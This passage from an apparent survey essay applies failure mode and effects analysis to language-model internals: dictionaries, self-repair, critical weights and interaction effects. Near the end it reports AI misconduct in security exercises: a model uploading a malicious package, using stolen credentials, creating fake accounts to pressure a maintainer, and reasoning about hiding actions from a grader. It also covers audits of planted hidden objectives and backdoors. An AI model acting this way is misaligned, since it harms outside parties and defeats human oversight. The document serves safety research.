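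Researchers took features from a larger dictionary and inserted them into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the feature overlapped with features already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

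A different problem with the larger dictionaries was that many of their features could be divided into parts. Leask and colleagues found this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people and German, among others. The division was only approximate, explaining 55% of the variance in the directions.

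The sparsity penalty can again explain the result. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one of them for a blue square, so it is sparser but represents no new information.

| Small dictionary | Large dictionary | Equivalent in a machine |
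|---|---|---|
| "Starts with L" | "Starts with capital L" and "starts with small l" | An assembly and its two parts |
| "Blue" and "square" | "Blue square" | One part that belongs to two assemblies |
| No close counterpart | "Make sure" | A part that belongs to no assembly |

Only the first row nests as an engineer would expect. If the "blue square" feature fails, an analyst cannot treat this as a failure of "blue", because "blue" also covers blue circles and triangles, which are unaffected. A reviewer could not check a worksheet for the small dictionary against one for the large dictionary by grouping rows.

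Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sparse autoencoder sizes and use the one that suits the task. This is sensible for a study of one behaviour, but a worksheet is meant to cover every failure, so there is no single task to guide the choice.

### Several explanations of one small network

A fixed list of neurons avoids all these problems, but two analysts can still disagree about what the neurons do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

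The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run alone. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for each. A placement of an algorithm in the network counted as a match only if changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms matched, with a total of 159 different placements.

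The same activation can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. An analyst who sets the threshold at 0.5 will call it an OR gate, and one who sets it at 1.5 will call it an AND gate. If a disturbance then raises the output from 1 to 1.6, the neuron has failed as an AND gate but not as an OR gate. The two analysts would list the same components but different failure modes.

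Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, so the count probably exaggerates the disagreement. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which is encouraging for language models because they learn many tasks. But larger networks had more explanations, and a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

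A unique explanation may not be necessary. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, an engineer may use either. For FMEA, however, they would have to predict the same behaviour when a component fails, and agreement on normal inputs does not guarantee that.

### Keeping the worksheet up to date

Developers often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on new examples. This can shift every weight slightly, so an analyst can't tell which rows of the worksheet need rechecking, whereas an engineer who changes one part of a pump usually can.

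Training a new dictionary for the new version would make it hard to separate changes in the model from differences between the dictionaries. In Llama 3 8B, 70% of the features failed to recur even though the model had not changed. An analyst who found the same turnover after fine-tuning could not attribute any of it to the fine-tuning. A fair comparison would need several dictionaries for each version.

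Researchers can instead reuse the old dictionary on the new model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a dictionary trained on the original model to read the activations of fine-tuned models, so that the features stay comparable. The list then stays the same by construction. But anything new the model has learned may end up in the reconstruction error, and an old feature may have new causes or effects. The analyst would have to remeasure the error and retest the labels.

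Evidence on how many features survive is clearer for pruning, in which developers set some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the computation it needs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) sorts features by how often they are active and finds, in three families of models, that the rarest fifth survive much better than the most frequent fifth. The proposed reason is that frequent features depend on weights that many features share. This is good news for an analyst worried about rare dangers, unlike the results for seeds, where rare features tended to be the least repeatable. The pattern may not hold for fine-tuning, which adjusts weights rather than removing them.

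A model retrained from scratch is a much harder case. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post, reports that dictionaries failed badly when moved between nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. The post argues that the copies had learned the same functions but had rotated them differently in activation space. If so, an analyst could not use the old dictionary unchanged, but might be able to carry the rows over after working out the rotation.

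Developers could also adapt the model to the worksheet. Barez and colleagues describe methods that fine-tune a model around a fixed dictionary, so that its activations remain sums of a few listed features while it largely keeps its performance. One of these methods also pushes the features' directions closer to right angles, which makes it easier to recover a unique set of active features. Each row could then keep its identifier from one model version to the next, as a part number does, although the analyst would still have to check that the feature did the same job.

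## Redundancy, interaction and the tracing of failure effects

Once analysts have a list of components, they need to work out how each failure would affect the output. Ablation can serve as fault injection, the engineering practice of breaking a part on purpose to see what happens.

The effects of disabling parts of a network vary widely. Disabling the attention heads that supply an answer may hardly change that answer, while setting a single weight to zero can ruin a model with billions of weights.

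### Backups that hide a part's importance

In the Mary and John task, GPT-2 gets its answer from attention heads called name movers, which copy the right name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that when these heads were disabled, other heads that do not normally copy the name took over. The paper calls them backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backup heads mask the effect of disabling the main name movers. GPT-2's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Disabling the three main name movers changed this margin by only 0.28. Disabling them together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of disabling each head separately.

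A worksheet row for the name movers would correctly record a small effect, because Lindsey's definition of a failure effect takes redundancy into account. An engineer would then give the backup its own row, as for the gas tank's relief valve. But the engineer knows about the relief valve from the drawings, and there are no such drawings showing the backup heads.

Testing units one at a time may not reveal a backup. Suppose unit A outputs 1, unit B outputs 1 minus A's value, and the network's answer is A + B. Normally B is 0 and the answer is 1. If A fails and outputs 0, B rises to 1 and the answer stays the same. Disabling only B changes nothing, but disabling both reduces the answer to 0. A useless unit C that always outputs 0 would give the same results as B in every single-unit test. Gong and colleagues prove that a unit's activation, its gradient and the effect of disabling it alone are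 not always enough to distinguish a backup from a useless unit.

A new method for finding backup components is to disable the main components, measure how much each remaining unit's effect on the output grows, and rank the units by that growth. Among GPT-2's 141 other heads, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. The new method works only when the analyst already knows which main components to disable.

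### How self-repair works

Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a part that researchers have removed. An early study, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), disabled whole attention layers in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When a middle layer was disabled, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred answer had lost. A later attention layer contributed more than usual, and late MLPs that normally lower the score of the preferred answer lowered it less.

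Some researchers had suspected that models learn self-repair from dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary, because their model repaired itself despite being trained without it. They were puzzled that a network would devote weights to compensating for damage that never occurs in use. They conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks a component, so a network benefits from having a substitute.

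Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's score with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. An analyst therefore couldn't rely on a worksheet entry such as "70% compensated" for any particular prompt.

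Part of the repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the final scores, the network divides the residual stream by a scale factor that depends on its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left counts for more. If *S* is the scale factor before the removal and *S*′ the factor after it, then in the simplest case

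change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original score is 15, *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, and the removed component directly contributed 0.5. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. More than half of the 0.5 loss is offset, although no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect might account for 30% of self-repair.

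They doubted that the rest had a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes one. The researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Many later units pushed against the right verdict even in the intact model, and pushed less when the researchers weakened the signal from the main neurons. On this account, a removed part seems to have a backup because units that already opposed its effect now oppose it less.

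The response of a later unit *r* follows a straight line:

contribution of *r* = own*ᵣ* + γ*ᵣ* λ

Here λ is the strength of the main neurons' signal. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the main neurons have the values they would have on a matching statement with the opposite answer. The unit contributes a constant own*ᵣ* through other routes, and γ*ᵣ* is negative for a counterweight. If own*ᵣ* is 1 and γ*ᵣ* is −3, the unit's contribution to the right verdict goes from −2 to 1 to 4 as λ falls from 1 to 0 to −1.

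Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and the other 16 passed the main signal on. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Slopes tended to be steeper when the weights connected the two units more closely (rank correlation 0.73), although the weights did not show the slope's sign.

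This could help analysts trace failures, because they could estimate the effect of a small error from tests of a larger one. However, this evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, analysts could find much of the compensation before breaking any component, though they would still miss perfectly dormant backups like unit B. The real backup name movers are probably not perfectly dormant, since they could be identified somewhat better than chance from measurements on the intact model.

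### Single weights that can ruin a model

Some neural networks have parts with no effective backup. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and it generated gibberish. When they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

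The weight belongs to an early MLP and produces one very large activation that passes unchanged through later layers. This activation is probably related to the dominant direction that sparse autoencoders handle badly. Removing the weight makes common words more likely and meaningful ones less likely. The intact model completed "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the" at 9.0%.

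An analyst could complete this worksheet row almost entirely from measurements:

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | One weight in the output matrix of the MLP in layer 2 of Llama-7B |
| Function | Produce a very large, constant activation |
| Failure mode | Value becomes zero |
| Local effect | The large activation shrinks by 75% |
| Next-level effect | Later layers receive the smaller activation |
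| Ultimate effect | Model generates gibberish |
| Detection | Compare the weight with a stored copy |
| Compensation | None adequate: restoring the activation recovers only about 42% of the lost accuracy |

This is an execution fault, so it can only happen if something alters the stored weight. One realistic cause is quantization, in which developers round the weights to save memory. Yu and colleagues found that a simple rounding method worked much better if it left these few weights intact.

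*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. Its results also show why an analyst has to define the required function before calling a part a single-point failure. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024, which makes the model useless for writing. The model's accuracy on one set of multiple-choice questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so it can still often pick the right answer from a list.

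In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed two of the largest weights and saw no effect. They chose these weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for critical weights by the activation spikes they cause. The five models may therefore have critical weights that Subramanian and colleagues missed.

Larger units can be critical too. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few "super experts" made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason. Removing three other experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. The set of super experts stayed much the same across languages, mathematics and code, so an analyst could list them once for each model.

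*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified four critical neurons in two small Llama models and tested the effect of disabling every combination of them. Disabling any one, two or three did mild damage, but disabling all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude. A worksheet that covered every individual failure and every pair of failures would miss this effect.

### Removing a unit and making it misfire

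Most ablation experiments remove a unit's contribution, but a learned error often consists of a unit being active when it shouldn't be. The usual ways of removing a unit can also put the network into a state that no input would produce.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Setting it to 4 on both would remove the difference. Many experiments instead set it to 0, far below the 3 it normally has on the false statement. On the true statement, this would cause much more apparent damage than losing the neuron's information would. On the false statement, the same ablation might strengthen the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues show that the size of this distortion varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts does not give a clean measure of the neuron's importance.

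Setting a component's output to zero can also disturb the scale factor. Rushing and Nanda found that removing one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's score, although the head had been supporting that token. Replacing the head's output with its average, or with its output on unrelated text, changed the scale less.

A learned feature is inactive on most tokens, so zero is a realistic value for it. Ablating the feature by setting it to zero is therefore a fair test of the failure in which it doesn't activate when it should. To test an unwarranted activation, the researcher must instead give the feature a value that it takes on some other input.

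Ahmad and colleagues did this by giving the main neurons their values from the matching statement with the opposite answer. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the combined margin in favour of the right verdicts from 7.78 to 3.67. The margin stayed positive, so on average the model still favoured the right answer when its most important neuron had the wrong value. This substitution is close to what an FMEA needs, because the neuron takes the substituted value on an actual statement and the researchers know what the value should have been.

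Neurons can also be far too active. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) increased the activation of 24 random neurons in each of several models until the output abruptly collapsed into repetition. It calculated a baseline strength for each neuron from the weights and one run of the model. The collapse typically occurred at 1.37 to 1.65 times this baseline in five Qwen and Llama models, but at 0.31 times in a Gemma 3 model.

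An analyst couldn't extend Ahmad and colleagues' straight line to such extreme values. Their results also level off once the main neurons go past the value for the opposite answer. The worksheet would need at least two failure modes for an overactive neuron, one within its normal range and one beyond it, and the analyst would have to find out whether any input can cause the second.

An analyst can also study realistic failures by collecting the model's own mistakes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to examine GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, where the model answered 79.7% of prompts correctly. The wrong answers are useful because nobody has chosen how far the activations depart from normal. However, the activation that caused each mistake is harder to identify, because many activations differ between a prompt the model gets right and one it gets wrong.

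The study of known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best example so far of combining the two approaches. Researchers started with a mistake the model made without intervention, then changed the features they suspected of causing it.

### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents arise from interactions between components that each work as intended. FMEA is poorly suited to finding such interactions because it starts from an assumed failure. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) describes Leveson's alternative model of accidents as a way to identify risks from interactions and nonlinearities in software.

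The gas tank could have such a problem if engineers added a second controller that opens an outlet valve at 9.5 bar, while the first still keeps the inlet open until the pressure reaches 10 bar. Gas would flow through the tank indefinitely, even though both controllers met their specifications and every sensor read correctly.

In a language model, one feature might be active on numbers in book titles and another on questions that ask for a year. Both should be active when a user asks when Orwell's *1984* came out. If each adds a little to the score for "1984", the sum could exceed the score for the correct answer, "1949". Both features would have activated correctly, so the analysis would have no wrong activation to record for either. Interference between features in superposition causes errors of the same general kind.

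Analysts sometimes examine failures in combination. Under NASA's sample ground rules for software, they treat two simultaneous component failures as credible for catastrophic hazards, but not three. For less severe "critical" hazards, they consider only single failures.

A list of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, that is about 580 trillion pairs. A computer that tested a million pairs a second would need 18 years to test them all on one prompt.

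Because activations are sparse, far fewer pairs occur together in ordinary operation. A token with 300 active features has only 44,850 pairs. Ten million such tokens contain at most about 450 billion different pairs, less than 0.1% of the total. An analyst looking for harmful combinations of correctly active features could start with those pairs.

This shortcut is less useful for failures, because a misfiring feature is active where it normally wouldn't be. If any one of the 34 million features might wrongly join the 300 active ones, there are about 10 billion possible pairs of a misfiring feature and an active one for a single token. Attention adds more pairs because it lets features at different tokens affect each other. Unusual prompts may also activate features together that were never active together in the sample.

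Grouping the features would reduce the number of pairs further. With 10,000 groups, there would be about 50 million pairs. Engineers do something similar when they treat an electronics box as one component. This approach works if parts in different boxes affect each other only through a few known connections.

Some evidence suggests that networks have this kind of structure. McGrath and colleagues found that disabling an attention layer changed the direct contributions of only a few later attention layers. Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts, so they might form a natural group. But Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks shared most of their attention heads and MLPs, so groups would overlap. An analyst also could not always add up their effects, because in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, slightly weakening two main neurons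 together had more effect on later units than the sum of weakening each alone.

A more practical approach may be to search for interactions with components that are already known to matter. The interaction between two units is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

interaction = effect of disabling both − effect of disabling A − effect of disabling B

For the earlier A + B network, this is 1 − 0 − 0, or 1. Gong and colleagues show that disabling a set of components changes a unit's effect by the sum of all its interactions with that set, including interactions among three or more units. Measuring this change takes only two runs for each candidate, plus two shared by all candidates. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but checking the other 141 heads against the three name movers takes 284 runs on each prompt.

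A version of the method that estimates the effects from gradients found the backups almost as well and might be practical for millions of features. The method gives only a unit's total interaction with the set, so it doesn't show which member the unit is backing up, and positive and negative interactions may cancel. The analyst also has to choose the set. Checking a chosen set is reasonable when looking for the backups of a known safeguard, but it would not rule out dangerous combinations elsewhere.

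### Common causes in the data and the input

NASA's rule that three simultaneous failures are not credible makes sense when the failures are independent. If each of four features misfires independently on one prompt in 1,000, all four misfire together on one prompt in a trillion, but if the same prompts trigger all four, the joint rate is still one in 1,000.

Units that learned from the same text and are processing the same prompt are unlikely to fail independently. A false statement that appears often in the training data could shape hundreds of units, some that store it and others that use it. Comparing these units with one another would not reveal the error, just as comparing two pressure sensors would not reveal that both were calibrated against the same faulty gauge.

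Training data can also damage a network without leaving an obviously broken part. *Linger and Lose* (2026) studies models whose weights can take only three values. When the training text contained a month that the models could not learn to predict, they lost knowledge they had already acquired. Removing the month or making it predictable from a person's first name prevented this collapse. Slowing the training of the output layer also prevented it, so the data were not the only factor. Statistics on the weights of the whole network showed nothing unusual when the collapse began, although they could have missed a change in a single layer.

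Ordinary models can suffer from shared flaws in their data too. According to *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026), repeated training on model-generated text adds errors that accumulate across generations. An analyst would find this cause more easily by reviewing where the data came from than by inspecting features.

An unfamiliar input can act as a common cause of failure during use, making many features misfire at once and increasing the reconstruction error, as apparently happened with the malware request in scrambled spelling. Experiments that change one unit and leave everything else normal are also weak because they don't reproduce this kind of failure. If a strange prompt makes a feature misfire, it has probably made the feature's backups misfire too, so the self-repair that researchers see in experiments may not occur during use.

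For a neural network, Lindsey's separate table of common causes could list errors in the training data, languages with little training text, scrambled or very long prompts, quantization and faults in the router. The analyst would test each cause directly, for example by scrambling many prompts and recording which features change, instead of disabling features and guessing what might disable them together. The table would be much shorter than a list of pairs of features, but the analyst could not be sure it included every kind of unfamiliar input.

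Lindsey uses the term common-mode failure for a design defect shared by every identical copy of a system. Running a second copy of a model to check the first gives little protection from learned errors, because both copies have the same weights. A model trained on different data would be a better check, to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

### The argument against explaining a network by its parts

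In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that this whole approach can work. They describe neural networks as complex systems, in which many weak, nonlinear connections produce behaviour that no part has on its own. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

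They also argue that a short explanation of a model that takes up terabytes must leave out most of its detail. It is most likely to omit the rare cases where no simple rule works, and risks often arise in those cases. They add that models often behave the same overall after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

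Neural networks give researchers a kind of access that meteorologists and psychologists lack. As McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know every weight, can read every activation, and can quickly make as many changes as they like. They can also rerun exactly the same prompt with one activation altered, whereas meteorologists cannot rerun yesterday's weather with one condition changed.

FMEA also doesn't require a short explanation. A worksheet can have millions of rows as long as a computer can search it and people can check the rows that matter. Networks tolerate the removal of layers only up to a point, which weakens the argument based on removing them. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* cites research in which performance stayed stable until the removals reached the early and middle layers, then collapsed abruptly. Yu and colleagues'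 single weight is an even clearer example of a part that matters by itself.

The objection about rare cases is harder to answer. Complete access lets researchers examine any prompt they think of, but a safety analyst also needs to know about prompts nobody has thought of. The straight-line relationships that Ahmad and colleagues found would help if they held for many tasks, since an analyst could then predict untested effects. So far, they have shown them only for single units on narrow tasks.

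Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting instead with patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one that corresponds to honesty, and then measuring or changing them. This resembles the functional approach to FMEA. It would give analysts functions that users care about and avoid most of the pairs. But the analyst would have to decide which patterns to look for, so the list could not reveal a kind of failure nobody had considered.

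## What analyses of model internals have found in practice

Researchers already use features, neurons and other internal measurements to investigate models that misbehave, although nobody has a complete list of a model's components. They either diagnose an observed failure by tracing it back to its cause, or start from a component and enumerate the failures it could cause, which may never have happened.

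FMEA lists possible failures before they happen. Before anyone had filled the gas tank, the analyst recorded in row TANK-07 that a problem with sensor A could make the tank vent gas all night. A technician who traced the venting to sensor A after it happened would be making a diagnosis.

### A model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a flaw that nobody had described to them. They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even where the scores were mistaken. One supposed mistake was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

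Four teams then examined the model without knowing the objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and failed. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the game does not show how much access to the internals helped.

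Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) partly separated the two in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave the misaligned model to AI agents with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy receives the activations **h** for a single token and writes a short text *z* about them. The other copy reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training lowers the average error

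*L* = E[‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖²]

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt version. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, and some of it is false. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, the text might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and they check conclusions by other methods.

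An analyst could not build a worksheet from this tool, because it produces a new text for every activation and has no dictionary of components to work through. The auditing game also differs from FMEA in that the auditors could stop once they had found the one planted flaw, whereas an FMEA analyst has to complete every row of the worksheet.

### From misbehaviour back to training

A model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for its cause by comparing sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-4o before and after such training. They picked out the features whose activity had risen most and tested them by raising and lowering their activations.

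One feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in ordinary text on the words of morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity in the original model produced malicious answers, and decreasing it in the misaligned models reduced them. In some models, its activity rose before behavioural tests detected anything wrong.

This was a diagnosis, since other researchers had already discovered the misbehaviour by asking models questions. The repair did not need features either, because further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough. The feature did provide a plausible mechanism and an earlier warning, and an analyst can now use it to ask what else in a training set might activate the toxic persona. A diagnosis can add a row to the next worksheet in this way, but only after the failure has occurred at least once.

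Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a fault in which early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, these texts referred to the language well before the model began writing in it.

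This led the researchers to look for a cause in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. A program that compared the language of each prompt with that of its reply could probably have found the same examples, but the internal analysis gave the researchers a reason to look for them.

### Investigations of real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, affecting people outside the company. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a network that the prompt described as simulated and without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected.

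In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation.

Anthropic relied mainly on reading what the model had done and written. The investigators also restarted the model from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model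 had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task.

Analysis of the activations added little. It "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. None of the methods identified a single root cause in training. Most of the findings came from simpler tools, but these could not establish what the model's internal state had been, which analysis of activations might one day do.

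Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. That gap concerns the operating conditions, which an FMEA analyst defines before listing any components. An analyst could have entered "exercise connected to the internet by mistake" in a worksheet without knowing anything about neurons or features.

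Another incident shows how hard it can be to agree on a cause. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise, this time with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

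XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, in separate investigations published on the same day, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training might explain it, or the newer models might have recognised the test. An analyst would need to know which explanation was right before recording the effect of the new training under "prevention".

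Analysing activations has helped more where a model's written reasoning left something out. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, describes one case in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. During training, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally, without writing it down, about how to hide its actions from the program that graded them. Anthropic also found that features related to concealment and manipulation were active while the model carried out forbidden actions. The transcript showed such actions but not the unwritten reasoning. The investigators still had a suspicious episode to start from, so this too was closer to diagnosing a failure than to enumerating possible ones.

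### Working forward from a list

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) resembles a parts catalogue. The team set out to find and label the safety-related features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, and published 1,758 features in four areas: pornography, politics, violence and terror.

The researchers found the features using 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, one query contained a sensitive concept, and the other was a language model's rewrite that removed the concept and changed as little else as possible. The selection program kept a feature if it was active on enough of the queries with the concept and on few of those without it. A reasoning model then described each selected feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well the activations it predicted correlated with the actual ones. With the best of three describing models, the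 average correlation was 0.33. About 80% of the descriptions scored above 0.2, the researchers' threshold for calling a feature interpretable.

The number of safety features depended heavily on how many features the dictionary could use at once. The table covers dictionaries for the MLP output of one middle layer.

| Features active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
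| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error yielded no safety features. An analyst who chose it for that reason would have concluded that this layer had nothing to catalogue, although a different setting would have produced more than a thousand rows to fill in.

The catalogue goes from internal units to possible problems, as FMEA does, but Weng and colleagues chose its four areas in advance. The method cannot find a feature for financial fraud because no query pair mentions it. The entries are also concepts rather than failure modes. A feature for violence may be active when a model writes a history lesson, helps plan an attack or refuses to help, and its label does not indicate which of these would be a failure. The comparisons in the table only rank dictionaries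 against one another, so they do not show whether the features identify harmful text better than an ordinary classifier would.

In the second part of their work on open models, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with simpler tools. For each kind of harm, they used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on what activated the neurons and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better still. Neurons are therefore most useful where nobody has yet collected labelled examples, which is likely for a newly suspected failure.

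Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit fine-tuned models, which is the closest of these cases to an FMEA. Fine-tuning leaves the list of neurons unchanged, so they could compare each neuron before and after it. They tried this on models that researchers had deliberately given a backdoor, emergent misalignment, or a trait picked up from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparison helped auditors find the hidden behaviour from the weights. Fine-tuning mostly seemed to reuse neurons' existing functions, so an analyst might be able to keep many of the original descriptions after an update.

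An auditor who works this way starts with a complete list of neurons and does not know the failure in advance. But comparing the model with its earlier version reveals only what fine-tuning changed, so the auditor would miss any flaw the earlier version already had. The flaws were also planted, which guaranteed that there was something to find.

Shone and Dunlap then examined published models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Those whose effect carried over to new questions seemed to work like a backdoor, in which a trigger changes the model's behaviour. If so, a prompt that avoids the trigger could bring the knowledge back. A test with ordinary questions would show low accuracy whether the knowledge was removed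 or hidden, so the developer might record the hazard as eliminated when it was only suppressed.

None of these studies went through a complete list of components, worked out how each could fail, and found a failure nobody had been looking for. The neuron audits covered a complete list but looked for changes, and *Safe-SAIL* looked for concepts chosen in advance.

### When simpler tools do as well

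Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tested whether they helped with practical tasks. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) compares two classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. One used a few features learned by a sparse autoencoder, and the other was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the original activations. The team had expected the feature-based classifier to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of prompt because its parts were interpretable, but it generally did worse.

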